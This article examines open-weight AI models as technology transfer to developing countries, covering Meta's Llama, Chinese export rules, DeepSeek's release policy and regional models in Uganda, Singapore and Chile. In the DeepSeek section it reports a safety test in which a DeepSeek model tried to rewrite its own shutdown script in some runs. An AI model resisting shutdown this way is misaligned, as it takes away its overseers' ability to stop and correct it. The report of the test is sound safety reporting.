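# Open-weight AI models as technology transfer to developing countries

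## What open weights hand over, and Meta's case for Llama

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify under its developer's licence. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. Since 2023, Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China have published the weights of capable language models. Other developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the models over the internet. Engineers call these models closed and the paid connection API access.

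Few countries have the chips, electricity and engineers to train a leading model, so most must rent or download one. Some companies, governments and researchers regard downloading as a form of technology transfer to developing countries that no government has to approve. Critics answer that a downloaded model is of limited use without computing power, local data and skilled people, and that it can create a new dependence. Much of the disagreement is about what the recipient receives.

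### What is in the download

A release normally consists of the weights, a description of the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights), some code for running the model, and a licence. Many developers add a technical report on how they trained and tested the model. They usually withhold the training data and the full code used to filter it and run the training. A release also does not transfer the developer's chips or staff.

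Meta's largest release of 2024 was a version of its Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Meta reported that it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, using up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it described the method at length. It did not publish the training text, so an outside team could learn a good deal from the report but could not repeat the work.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, decided in 2024 that an open-source AI model must come with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for a skilled person to build an equivalent model. Meta calls Llama open source although it does not meet this definition, and Chinese official texts use the term just as loosely. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, emphasizes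 that users can run an open-weight model locally, fine-tune it and deploy it without continuing to depend on a central provider.

### Knowledge that does not fit in a file

Technology transfer, in the full sense, means passing equipment, designs and know-how from one country to another so that the recipient can use the technology, adapt it and eventually produce it. Trade law has no agreed definition. *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (Moon, 2008) borrowed one from New Zealand's reports to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which listed four channels: physical equipment, human skills, designs and blueprints, and links between producers. Model weights don't fit neatly into any of these. A technical report is somewhat like a blueprint, but the weights themselves don't show how to build the model. They are more like a finished machine, though copying them costs almost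 nothing.

Written knowledge is easy to pass on, but tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's name for what people know and cannot fully put into words, spreads mostly through people who have it. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins reported on British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None had built a working one from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Training a large model also takes a lot of tacit judgement, such as which data to discard or whether a training run that has started to go wrong will recover.

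In 1990, the innovation scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the name "absorptive capacity" to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject, so a firm that does its own research also becomes better at using other people's. Development economists have since applied the idea to countries. Writing from within Thailand's foreign ministry, Yankittikul (2025) applies it to open AI models in *Appropriate Technology for the Digital Age*. Yankittikul argues that models such as DeepSeek's lower the financial and technical barriers, but that "technical diffusion alone is not enough" where electricity, schooling and research are weak.

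A country could gain four separate things from a published model:

- Use. Teachers, clerks or programmers put questions to the model and get answers. API access gives them this too, with no download at all.
- Adaptation. Local engineers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, to suit it to a language or a task. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning, but on their own servers and on their own terms.
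- Independent hosting. The model runs on machines the country controls, so sensitive data can stay at home and no foreign company can withdraw the service or swap the model for another.
- The ability to build the next one. This requires the data, the chips and the experienced people, which is to say nearly everything the release leaves out.

Open weights help most with adapting models and hosting them independently, which closed models allow only in part or not at all. They contribute least to the ability to build new models.

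### What governments have promised and withheld

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, came into force in 1995 and contains the nearest thing to a binding promise of technology transfer. The agreement obliges members to protect patents and copyright, and many developing countries regard technology transfer as what they should receive in return. Under Article 66.2, developed countries must "provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage transfer to the least developed countries, so that those countries can create "a sound and viable technological base".

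This duty is only to encourage technology transfer, and as Moon points out, no government has to transfer anything itself. Moon reviewed all the reports that developed countries filed from 1999 to 2007 and found 292 programmes. Only 64, or 22 percent, both targeted least developed WTO members and involved some technology transfer, even under a generous definition that included scholarships and support for schools. Spain had reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, a region with no least developed countries by Moon's count.

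Reporting has grown since then. The WTO (2023) counted more than 750 programmes for the years 2018 to 2020, but the number of programmes is a poor measure of how much technology moved. The LDC Group (2018), which represents the least developed members, asked the TRIPS Council to decide what "incentives" means. Members were still debating the developed countries' reports in 2026, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*. The TRIPS article also excludes most of the developing world, because it covers only countries the UN classes as least developed. That category includes Uganda and Tanzania but not India, Brazil, Kenya or Indonesia.

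The relevant text on AI itself is the UN General Assembly's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). China introduced the draft, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. Its wording on technology transfer is weak. The phrase it uses, both times the subject comes up, is "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". The preamble lists this as an example of the means that could narrow the gap between countries. In paragraph 5 the Assembly "encourages" member states, particularly developed ones, to increase several kinds of cooperation, including transfer on those terms. The resolution is not binding, and "mutually agreed" leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse.

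Elsewhere in the same text, the Assembly notes the benefits of open models in spreading AI, along with their potential risks, and encourages states to consider both. It does not describe open models as a transfer of technology. In a sense they fall outside its formula, because the developer sets the terms alone and the user can only accept or decline them.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI diffusion rule. It put new export controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, on model weights. According to the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials would presume approval of chip licences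 until a country reached its allocation and refuse them after that, with exceptions for allies and small orders. The controls on weights covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models.

The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so each stronger open release would have freed some closed models from control. The rule would have capped the supply of chips to countries outside the circle of allies but left every published model available to them. Of the four gains, it would have most restricted the ability to build. An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the rule as a sign of "a tightening grip on model-sharing" that could hurt African developers, but did not mention the exemption for open-weight models, which those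 developers can download.

The rule never came into operation because the Trump administration began to rescind it on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that the department promised a replacement but did not say what it would contain or when it would come. Washington seems not to have restricted open weights since. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which it did not plan to publish. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the framework apparently did not cover open-weight models.

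### Llama, the first prominent case

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, but only to researchers who applied and only for non-commercial use. The company presented it as a way to democratise access, since people without large computing facilities could use a fairly small, efficient model to study the technology. Within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, and after that the application process did very little to control who could get them. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and made it free for most commercial uses as well.

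Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case that open models benefit people worldwide in a July 2024 letter that accompanied the 405-billion-parameter model. In the passage quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, he argued that open source would let "more people around the world" share in AI's benefits and would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. A Meta post from the same week, excerpted in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024), added that technology is deployed "more equitably" when it is open. Neither passage mentions developing countries or includes a promise that anyone will be able to build such a model. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, giving them away cost it less than it would have cost a competitor.

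The licence was permissive by commercial standards. Users could run Llama, modify it, build products on it and pass on their modified versions, free of charge. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, but this clause was aimed at Meta's largest rivals and affected almost no firms in developing countries. Other terms restricted developers more. Llama 2's licence barred them from using the model's output to improve other language models, a common and cheap way to train a new one. Meta relaxed this in July 2024, on condition that the new model's name begin with "Llama". An accompanying policy prohibited military use and certain other uses.

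It is hard to enforce any of this once someone has downloaded the file. *An Open Door*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, mentions that researchers in China developed a potential military tool from Llama. The same lack of control protects an ordinary user in Nairobi or Dhaka, whose copy keeps working whatever Meta later decides.

Meta's statements of 2023 and 2024 are no longer a reliable guide to what it will release next. It published two Llama 4 models in April 2025 under similar terms, but that July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. The older Llama models remain available to download, and developers in several countries have built on them.

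### The argument in premises

The case for open weights as technology transfer can be put as follows:

1. Governments that hold advanced AI will not transfer it to developing countries on any large scale.
2. A model's capability lies in its weights, which store the result of the expensive training.
3. Anyone may download published weights, run them and change them.

The modest conclusion is that people in developing countries can use and adapt capable AI that no government agreed to give them. The more ambitious one is that this access gives their countries the technology itself, and with it the means to produce their own AI.

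Zuckerberg and Meta argued for access. CSIS does too, with more attention to poor countries. Its paper holds that governments can "leapfrog" the time and cost of creating a model by adapting an existing one, as long as they also develop infrastructure and programming talent. In *DeepSeek R1*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Quansah (2025) makes the same point about Africa, where developers can download the Chinese model and fine-tune it for Swahili, Hausa or Amharic.

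Quansah also comes closest to making the claim about capacity, arguing that if a Chinese laboratory with limited funds could match the best American systems, African countries could do as well or better with strategic investment. But that argument rests on DeepSeek's example, and it would hold even if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret. Quansah then lists what Africa still lacks, beginning with computing power. China also has an interest in the larger claim, because it has made open-source AI part of its offer to developing countries.

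Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, takes a position in between. *The Open-Weight Paradox* mainly makes a safety argument, that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative pushes their use out of sight. But it starts from the premise that most of the Global South cannot train large models, which makes open weights one of the main routes to AI capacity there. Countries can download smaller models that run on ordinary servers, "partially bypassing" the hardware barrier. Gomes acknowledges the risk that people who are free to adapt a model can also remove its safeguards.

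In the same paper, Gomes objects that access to AI is not the same as the capacity to develop it. Gomes considers the hope that the gap will close by itself as AI gets cheaper, and grants that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years. But that was the cost of inference, which means running a finished model. Training remains expensive and concentrated, and running someone else's model cheaply does not teach a country to train one, or to align one with its own institutions and languages. A country that relies on a commercial API for cheap access has replaced a shortage of hardware with dependence on a platform.

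The objection is strongest against premise 2. The weights give recipients the capability to answer questions and write code, which is enough for the claim about access, but not the capability to train such models themselves. Brookings also challenges premise 3, arguing that developers alone decide what to share and with whom, and can stop sharing. Meta's course since 2025 supports this, although stopping affects only future models. A country that relies on open releases to keep up depends on companies it cannot influence to keep publishing.

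Defenders of the larger claim can reply by citing Cohen and Levinthal, who argue that the ability to absorb a technology grows out of earlier work on related problems. If so, engineers who spend a few years fine-tuning and hosting a downloaded model are doing earlier work of this kind, which customers of a closed service mostly don't do, and the weights are worth having partly for that practice. Whether the practice ever leads to a locally built model will depend a good deal on whether someone in the country can pay those engineers to stay and find them the chips.

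## China's offer of open-source AI to developing countries

China introduced the UN resolution of July 2024 and within three months published a programme to accompany it, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024). The plan has ten lines of action. In nine of them, China or its government "is ready to" do something, such as set up joint laboratories, cooperate on models for farming and health care, or develop language data. Only one line contains a number, which is the 10 workshops and seminars the government would hold by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. The plan gives no budget, quantity of chips or list of recipients. Its one mention of open source is that Chinese companies and industry alliances are ready to build it "in a responsible manner".

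### Later promises

Open source had a much larger place in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan called for cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation and the free movement of "non-sensitive" technical resources. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) highlights the plan's aim of helping the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". But the plan mostly describes what all countries should do, and it commits China to very little that is measurable.

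At the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Its 29 founding members include Indonesia, Brazil, Senegal and Pakistan. Chatham House describes all 29 as Global South countries, although they include Russia. Xi promised help with capacity building "to bridge the AI and digital divides". Chatham House also reports a plan for about 5,000 training places, through cooperation centres in groups that include the African Union, ASEAN and BRICS.

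Xi went further at the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, saying that China would lead the creation of an "open-source zone for artificial intelligence" for the group's 11 members, according to Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). Developers in those countries can already download published models, so the zone would help them only if it also provided servers or experienced engineers.

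Most of this is still only promised. The government had held one capacity-building workshop by the time it published the 2024 plan. The 5,000 places would make a real but small contribution to absorptive capacity. The African Union and ASEAN have 66 member states between them, so each country would get about 75 places on average even if the other groups received none. The models are the part of the offer that a developer in Accra or Lima can already check, and private companies supplied them for their own reasons.

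### Why the companies publish

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in written steps before it answers, and it came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. The policy site Digital Watch lists its price as $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1. Anyone could also download the weights for free under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use. DeepSeek expressly let users train other models on R1's output, whereas Llama 2's licence had forbidden this use of Llama 2's output.

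The government seems to have taken up open-source AI only after this success. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that many Chinese officials had probably not known how close their own companies were to the leaders in AI. In February 2025 Xi met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, along with the heads of much larger firms. By July open source was part of China's diplomacy.

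Liang had explained the company's reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. In Liang's view, keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, because others catch up. The lasting advantage is the team and the know-how it accumulates, and publishing helps attract good people. Liang believed that this know-how was worth more than the weights and would stay with the company after it gave them away, which is close to what Collins found with lasers.

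Webster adds less idealistic motives. Releasing an open model brings a startup attention, which helps it raise money. Chinese laboratories are also short of chips and find it hard to serve many customers while training the next model, so they give up less than OpenAI would by letting others run the current one. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and developers who build on its Qwen models may become cloud customers. The state benefits too, since people who work with Chinese technology may think better of China, and cheap models undercut American companies while Washington is restricting China's access to chips.

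None of these motives requires a company to publish everything. In 2025 Alibaba released most of its Qwen models under permissive licences but sold its largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as services. But it has since opened a version of the very large Qwen3.8-Max. On 4 December 2026 it opened the far smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters.

The licence Moonshot issued for Kimi K2 in July 2025 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Like Meta's 700-million clause, this affected almost nobody in a developing country. K2's successor, Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, came out just before the Shanghai conference of July 2026. By August it ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two Anthropic models, so a country that could run it would have had something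 very near the best AI in the world.

### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The 2025 plan had called for "non-sensitive" resources to flow freely, and the ministries were now proposing which technologies to treat as sensitive.

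They would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", the most closely guarded class in Chinese data law, and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. A longer list of technologies would need a licence. In the magazine South Reviews, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the tests for large models, any one of which is enough:

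- training with at least 10^26 computational operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- capability in the world's top ten.

The 10^26 figure also appeared in the American diffusion rule. The parameter count is a crude measure, since a large model can be mediocre, but it is easy to check. Unlike the other two tests, the capability test depends on whether a model ranks in the top ten, so its threshold rises as models improve. Any Chinese model that matches the world's best will therefore need a licence, however cheap or common such models become.

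Several existing models cross one of these thresholds. According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies by ranking in the top ten. The ministries exempted technology that is already public through open source or academic papers, without which the rules would seriously affect users abroad. The exemption covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu never published it.

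The rule for future open releases is slightly different. The commerce ministry told the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that these releases would get automatic licences, so a company could more or less report a release and go ahead. The financial news group Caixin (财新网) makes the same distinction in the summary of *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

The ministry's answers to 谢 and 黄 amount to this treatment of a model that meets one of the tests for restriction:

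| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Downloads a new open release | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Has an unpublished model installed on local servers | Export, needing a licence |
| Uses a copy on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Uses it through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
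| Runs a lightweight version on a local device | Not an export of the model |

The ministry's criterion is whether restricted technology leaves China. It does when a government office in Dakar installs the model in its own data centre, but not when a clerk there sends questions to a server in China and receives only answers. China's regulators therefore treat handing over weights as a transfer of technology. This is a legal classification that also covers sales of patents and licences, and it leaves open whether the recipient could ever build such a model.

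The distinction matters to a government that wants AI it can control. Access to a model on a Chinese company's servers will be the easiest option to buy, but it also leaves the buyer most dependent on the company. Hosting an unpublished model independently requires a licence, unless the company keeps the copy on its own cloud. A company would also face slightly less paperwork if it didn't publish a powerful new model, although an automatic licence should make that a minor consideration.

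The ministry promised WAICO members easier terms when they need technology for joint training or other cooperation. Any country can download published weights, so this preference can only matter for technology that Chinese companies have not published. If China applies the preference generously, members could receive technology they cannot download. The preference also gives governments a reason to join.

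Worries about developing countries do not seem to have prompted the draft. 荣 traces it partly to Manus, a Chinese startup whose AI agent became famous in 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The October announcement, printed in full in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), looks like a response to such deals. It requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control.

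### Is Beijing keeping the door open?

Registration began immediately, before the final catalogue was ready. On 22 October 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the first results in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. It said that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and had then open-sourced their technology and licensed it overseas. The announcement requires companies to state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. This is milder than the official review and approval suggested by the headline of Stan's (2026) English report, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters.

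If the post is right, the procedure took less than a week, which supports the view that Beijing wants to monitor the flow and has no plan to stop it. The same account gives the official case for openness. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so open weights let many more institutions examine the risks. The account contrasts this openness with an American approach of sharing powerful AI only with allies. The argument is reasonable, but the account omits the diffusion rule's exemption for open weights.

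The opposite reading draws on a Financial Times report, cited by Chatham House, that before October Chinese government agencies had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights at all. Some comments in state media also sound less generous than Xi's speeches. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan said that the catalogue would keep China's cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked" by other countries. An unnamed solar executive in the same article praised a strategy of opening up mature technologies while guarding advanced ones, which would leave developing countries with older models if applied to AI.

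Webster, writing two months before the draft, thinks Beijing has not decided whether to commit to open weights. Some observers saw such a commitment in Xi's statement in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness", but the phrase dates from a 2017 plan, older than today's language models, and the next of the four points in his speech was about security and control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to trigger one. The government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 but evidently did not think the risk was great enough.

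Events so far fit the first reading better. No one has reported a refused release, and Alibaba was still releasing open models in December. But the registrations and licences also give officials a routine opportunity to refuse a release, which they lacked before. If they ever delay an automatic licence for a model near the top of the rankings, that will show that the policy has changed. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Their announcement set no date for the final catalogue, and registration continues until the catalogue takes effect.

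### DeepSeek's own gate

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy that assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek can therefore offer a model as a service without releasing its weights.

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It can release a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model after ordinary safety checks. If the new model equals or beats the best open-weight model in any area, DeepSeek must analyse the risks further, reduce them and get approval from an internal ethics committee. It can release a model that reaches the level of the leading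 closed models only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

Weights are treated more strictly because they are released without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) mentions a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without such filters and in 12 percent with them. DeepSeek will now test every release candidate without the filters.

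Under this design, a DeepSeek release gets the heaviest scrutiny when it would bring open models closer to closed ones. The standard also depends on competitors' releases. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model first, a DeepSeek model that would have needed the committee's approval may no longer need it. A model that is better only at Hausa or crop advice should pass easily, although dangerous ability tends to rise with general ability.

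DeepSeek says that it still believes in open weights, and it set its risk management policy itself, so it can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, published in the business daily Yicai, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's commercial interests could favour either releasing its best weights or withholding them, since withholding them might sell more API access.

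### Pressure from Washington

American politicians have tried to limit the use of Chinese models, mostly at home. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. Another bill, introduced that June, would have kept Chinese models out of federal agencies. Neither would have had much direct effect on developers in countries such as Indonesia. An import ban could have caused trouble for Hugging Face, the American site where DeepSeek and most other developers post their weights, but Alibaba runs a similar site called ModelScope.

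Access to chips matters more. Chinese laboratories cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, so many have rented them in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times of Singapore reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to these rented chips. Countries that rely on those releases would wait longer for them, even if Beijing licensed each one on the day of application.

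Closed American models are not a dependable substitute. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The restrictions were temporary, but users abroad could have done nothing about them. There are more American open models than a year ago. Nvidia has released Nemotron 3.5, and in October 2026 Meta returned to publishing open models with one it called the strongest in the United States.

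## Language models built on open weights in Uganda, Southeast Asia and Latin America

Language models work far better in English or Chinese than in Luganda or Khmer because developers train them mostly on web text, which contains little Luganda or Khmer. Groups in Uganda, Singapore and Chile have each downloaded a foreign base model and trained it further for their own region.

These projects follow much the same steps. Engineers first continue the model's pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token, using text from the region. They then fine-tune it on sample questions and answers so that it follows instructions. Some finish by training it to prefer the better of two answers.

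### Sunflower

In October 2025 Sunbird AI, a non-profit research organisation in Kampala, released the language model Sunflower in two sizes, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Uganda has about 40 languages, and Sunbird wanted one model for nearly all of them. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes building the model on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but does not explain the choice. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, calls the choice practical because Qwen was cheap and performed well.

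The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scored 25.2 percent on the Luganda questions in AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25 percent, so its ability in Luganda can't be why the developers chose it.

Much of the text Sunbird needed was not online. The team began with public collections, including Bible translations in 28 languages, some in archaic forms. It scanned out-of-print books, school textbooks and dictionaries. It also transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from Simba FM, a local radio station, using a version of OpenAI's open speech-recognition model Whisper that it had fine-tuned for ten Ugandan languages. For languages that still had too little text, the team machine-translated English sentences with a system built on NLLB, an open model from Meta. Open weights therefore helped produce the training data as well as the final model. After cleaning,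 the collection came to about 0.75 billion characters, or roughly 1,500 ordinary books.

Continued pre-training of the larger model took about eight hours on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Renting those chips for that long costs a few hundred dollars, so the translators, scanning and salaries surely cost far more. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the work. The fine-tuned model still produced made-up facts and sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase. Training it on pairs of good and bad answers reduced both faults, but some made-up facts remained.

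To test translation, the team had professional translators put 100 AI-written English sentences about everyday settings, such as banking and farming, into 31 Ugandan languages. The main measure was chrF, which compares the characters in a translation with those in a reference version and here runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over translation into and out of English, Qwen 3 32B scored 0.19 and the larger Sunflower 0.40. Into English, Sunflower scored 0.44, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.41 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.35. A Sunflower model had the highest chrF in 24 of the 31 languages. But on BLEU, another standard measure, Sunflower and Gemini were almost level when translating out of English.

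Sunflower did much worse on general knowledge than on translation. It scored 42 percent on AfriMMLU across Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, compared with 28 percent for Qwen 3 and 65 percent for GPT-4o. A small team had trained it for translation, where it beat the closed models of the day, but it remained far behind them on science and history questions in the same languages. Both closed models are now out of date, so Sunflower may no longer lead in translation.

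Volunteers also tested the model and caught faults that a team abroad would probably have missed. For example, when they wrote in Dopadhola, Sunflower sometimes replied in Acholi, a related language that made up more of its training text.

### From Qwen to Gemma

For newer work, Sunbird AI turned to Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), citing a report in Foreign Policy, attributes the change to several advantages of the smaller Gemma models. They cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can be trained to process speech, which matters where many people can't read. Sunbird kept working with Qwen as well, and the models it listed on Hugging Face in mid-2026 included work on both Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4.

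This suggests that developers are only weakly locked in to any one family of open models. Sunbird has to retrain when it changes its base model, but it keeps its training text, tests and experience, and the computing is cheap. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can usually keep the training text too, but loses the tuned model if the provider withdraws it. Sunbird still depends on foreign companies to keep publishing good models.

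Training a model from scratch would remove that dependence. allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026) reports that Vambo AI, a South African startup, trained its MORENA model this way for 12 African languages plus English and French. MORENA has 1.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as the larger Sunflower model.

### SEA-LION

SEA-LION is a family of models from Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore. Many of the people it is meant for live in poorer countries such as Indonesia, Cambodia and Myanmar. But Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, so SEA-LION is weak evidence of what a developing country could do alone.

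AI Singapore has also changed base models repeatedly. *SEA-LION* (2025) introduced the third version of its models, built on Llama and Gemma for 11 languages. The fourth version used Gemma and Qwen, with one Gemma model trained on about 500 billion more tokens and a Qwen model on 100 billion, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). In September 2026 the programme moved to Nvidia's Nemotron 3, as its engineers describe in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026).

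On AI Singapore's own tests of Southeast Asian languages, the 30-billion-parameter version improved from 46 to 52 and the 120-billion version from 49 to 63, with especially large gains in Tamil and Burmese. Local text may not account for all of the improvement, because the engineers also used a stronger "teacher" model to grade the new model's answers.

The engineers found that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, was a limitation. Nemotron's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous one did. A Khmer document therefore takes up about five times as much of what the model can read at once, and takes more computation to process. The engineers kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing the model's input and output layers. They concluded that simply adding training text may bring diminishing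 returns in languages the vocabulary covers poorly.

The new training text contained no material collected for Filipino, so any improvement in Filipino had to carry over from other languages.

### LatamGPT

Base models already handle Spanish and Portuguese well, so the LatamGPT project focused mainly on knowledge of the region. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, which involved more than 200 people in 15 countries, according to Tech Policy Press. The model is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and remains subject to Meta's licence, although some news reports described it as built entirely in Latin America. The team names the base model in its model card, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, and the official LatamGPT page includes the base in the model's name.

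CENIA released the weights in June 2026 after further training on about 297 billion tokens. Latin American names and dialect words are so rare in web text that a model has few examples to learn from, according to *Latam GPT*, a presentation by the project's head of pre-training (Florez, 2026). The team collected material from universities, national libraries and congresses, much of which no web crawler had reached.

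IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* put Latam-GPT's small budget at $550,000, from CENIA and the Development Bank of Latin America. The first training ran on Amazon's cloud, but CENIA planned to move later versions to a supercomputer in northern Chile. In October 2026 Microsoft promised $250,000 in cloud credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

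Florez put the cost of training the 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens at $360,000, compared with $1.2 million to train a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens. Meta had trained Llama on more than 15 trillion. Engineers estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.3 × 10^23 operations for CENIA's run. By the same formula, Meta had used about 50 times as much compute to train the model that CENIA downloaded.

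The further training also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, an English test of general knowledge, from 73 to 63 percent, according to Florez's slides. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. CENIA published no scores with the weights, so Vladimir Araujo ran an independent test in Spanish for *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. LatamGPT scored 45.8 on an exam of reasoning and knowledge, while Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 61.5. Araujo suspects forgetting but can't prove it, because CENIA has not released the version of the model from before fine-tuning.

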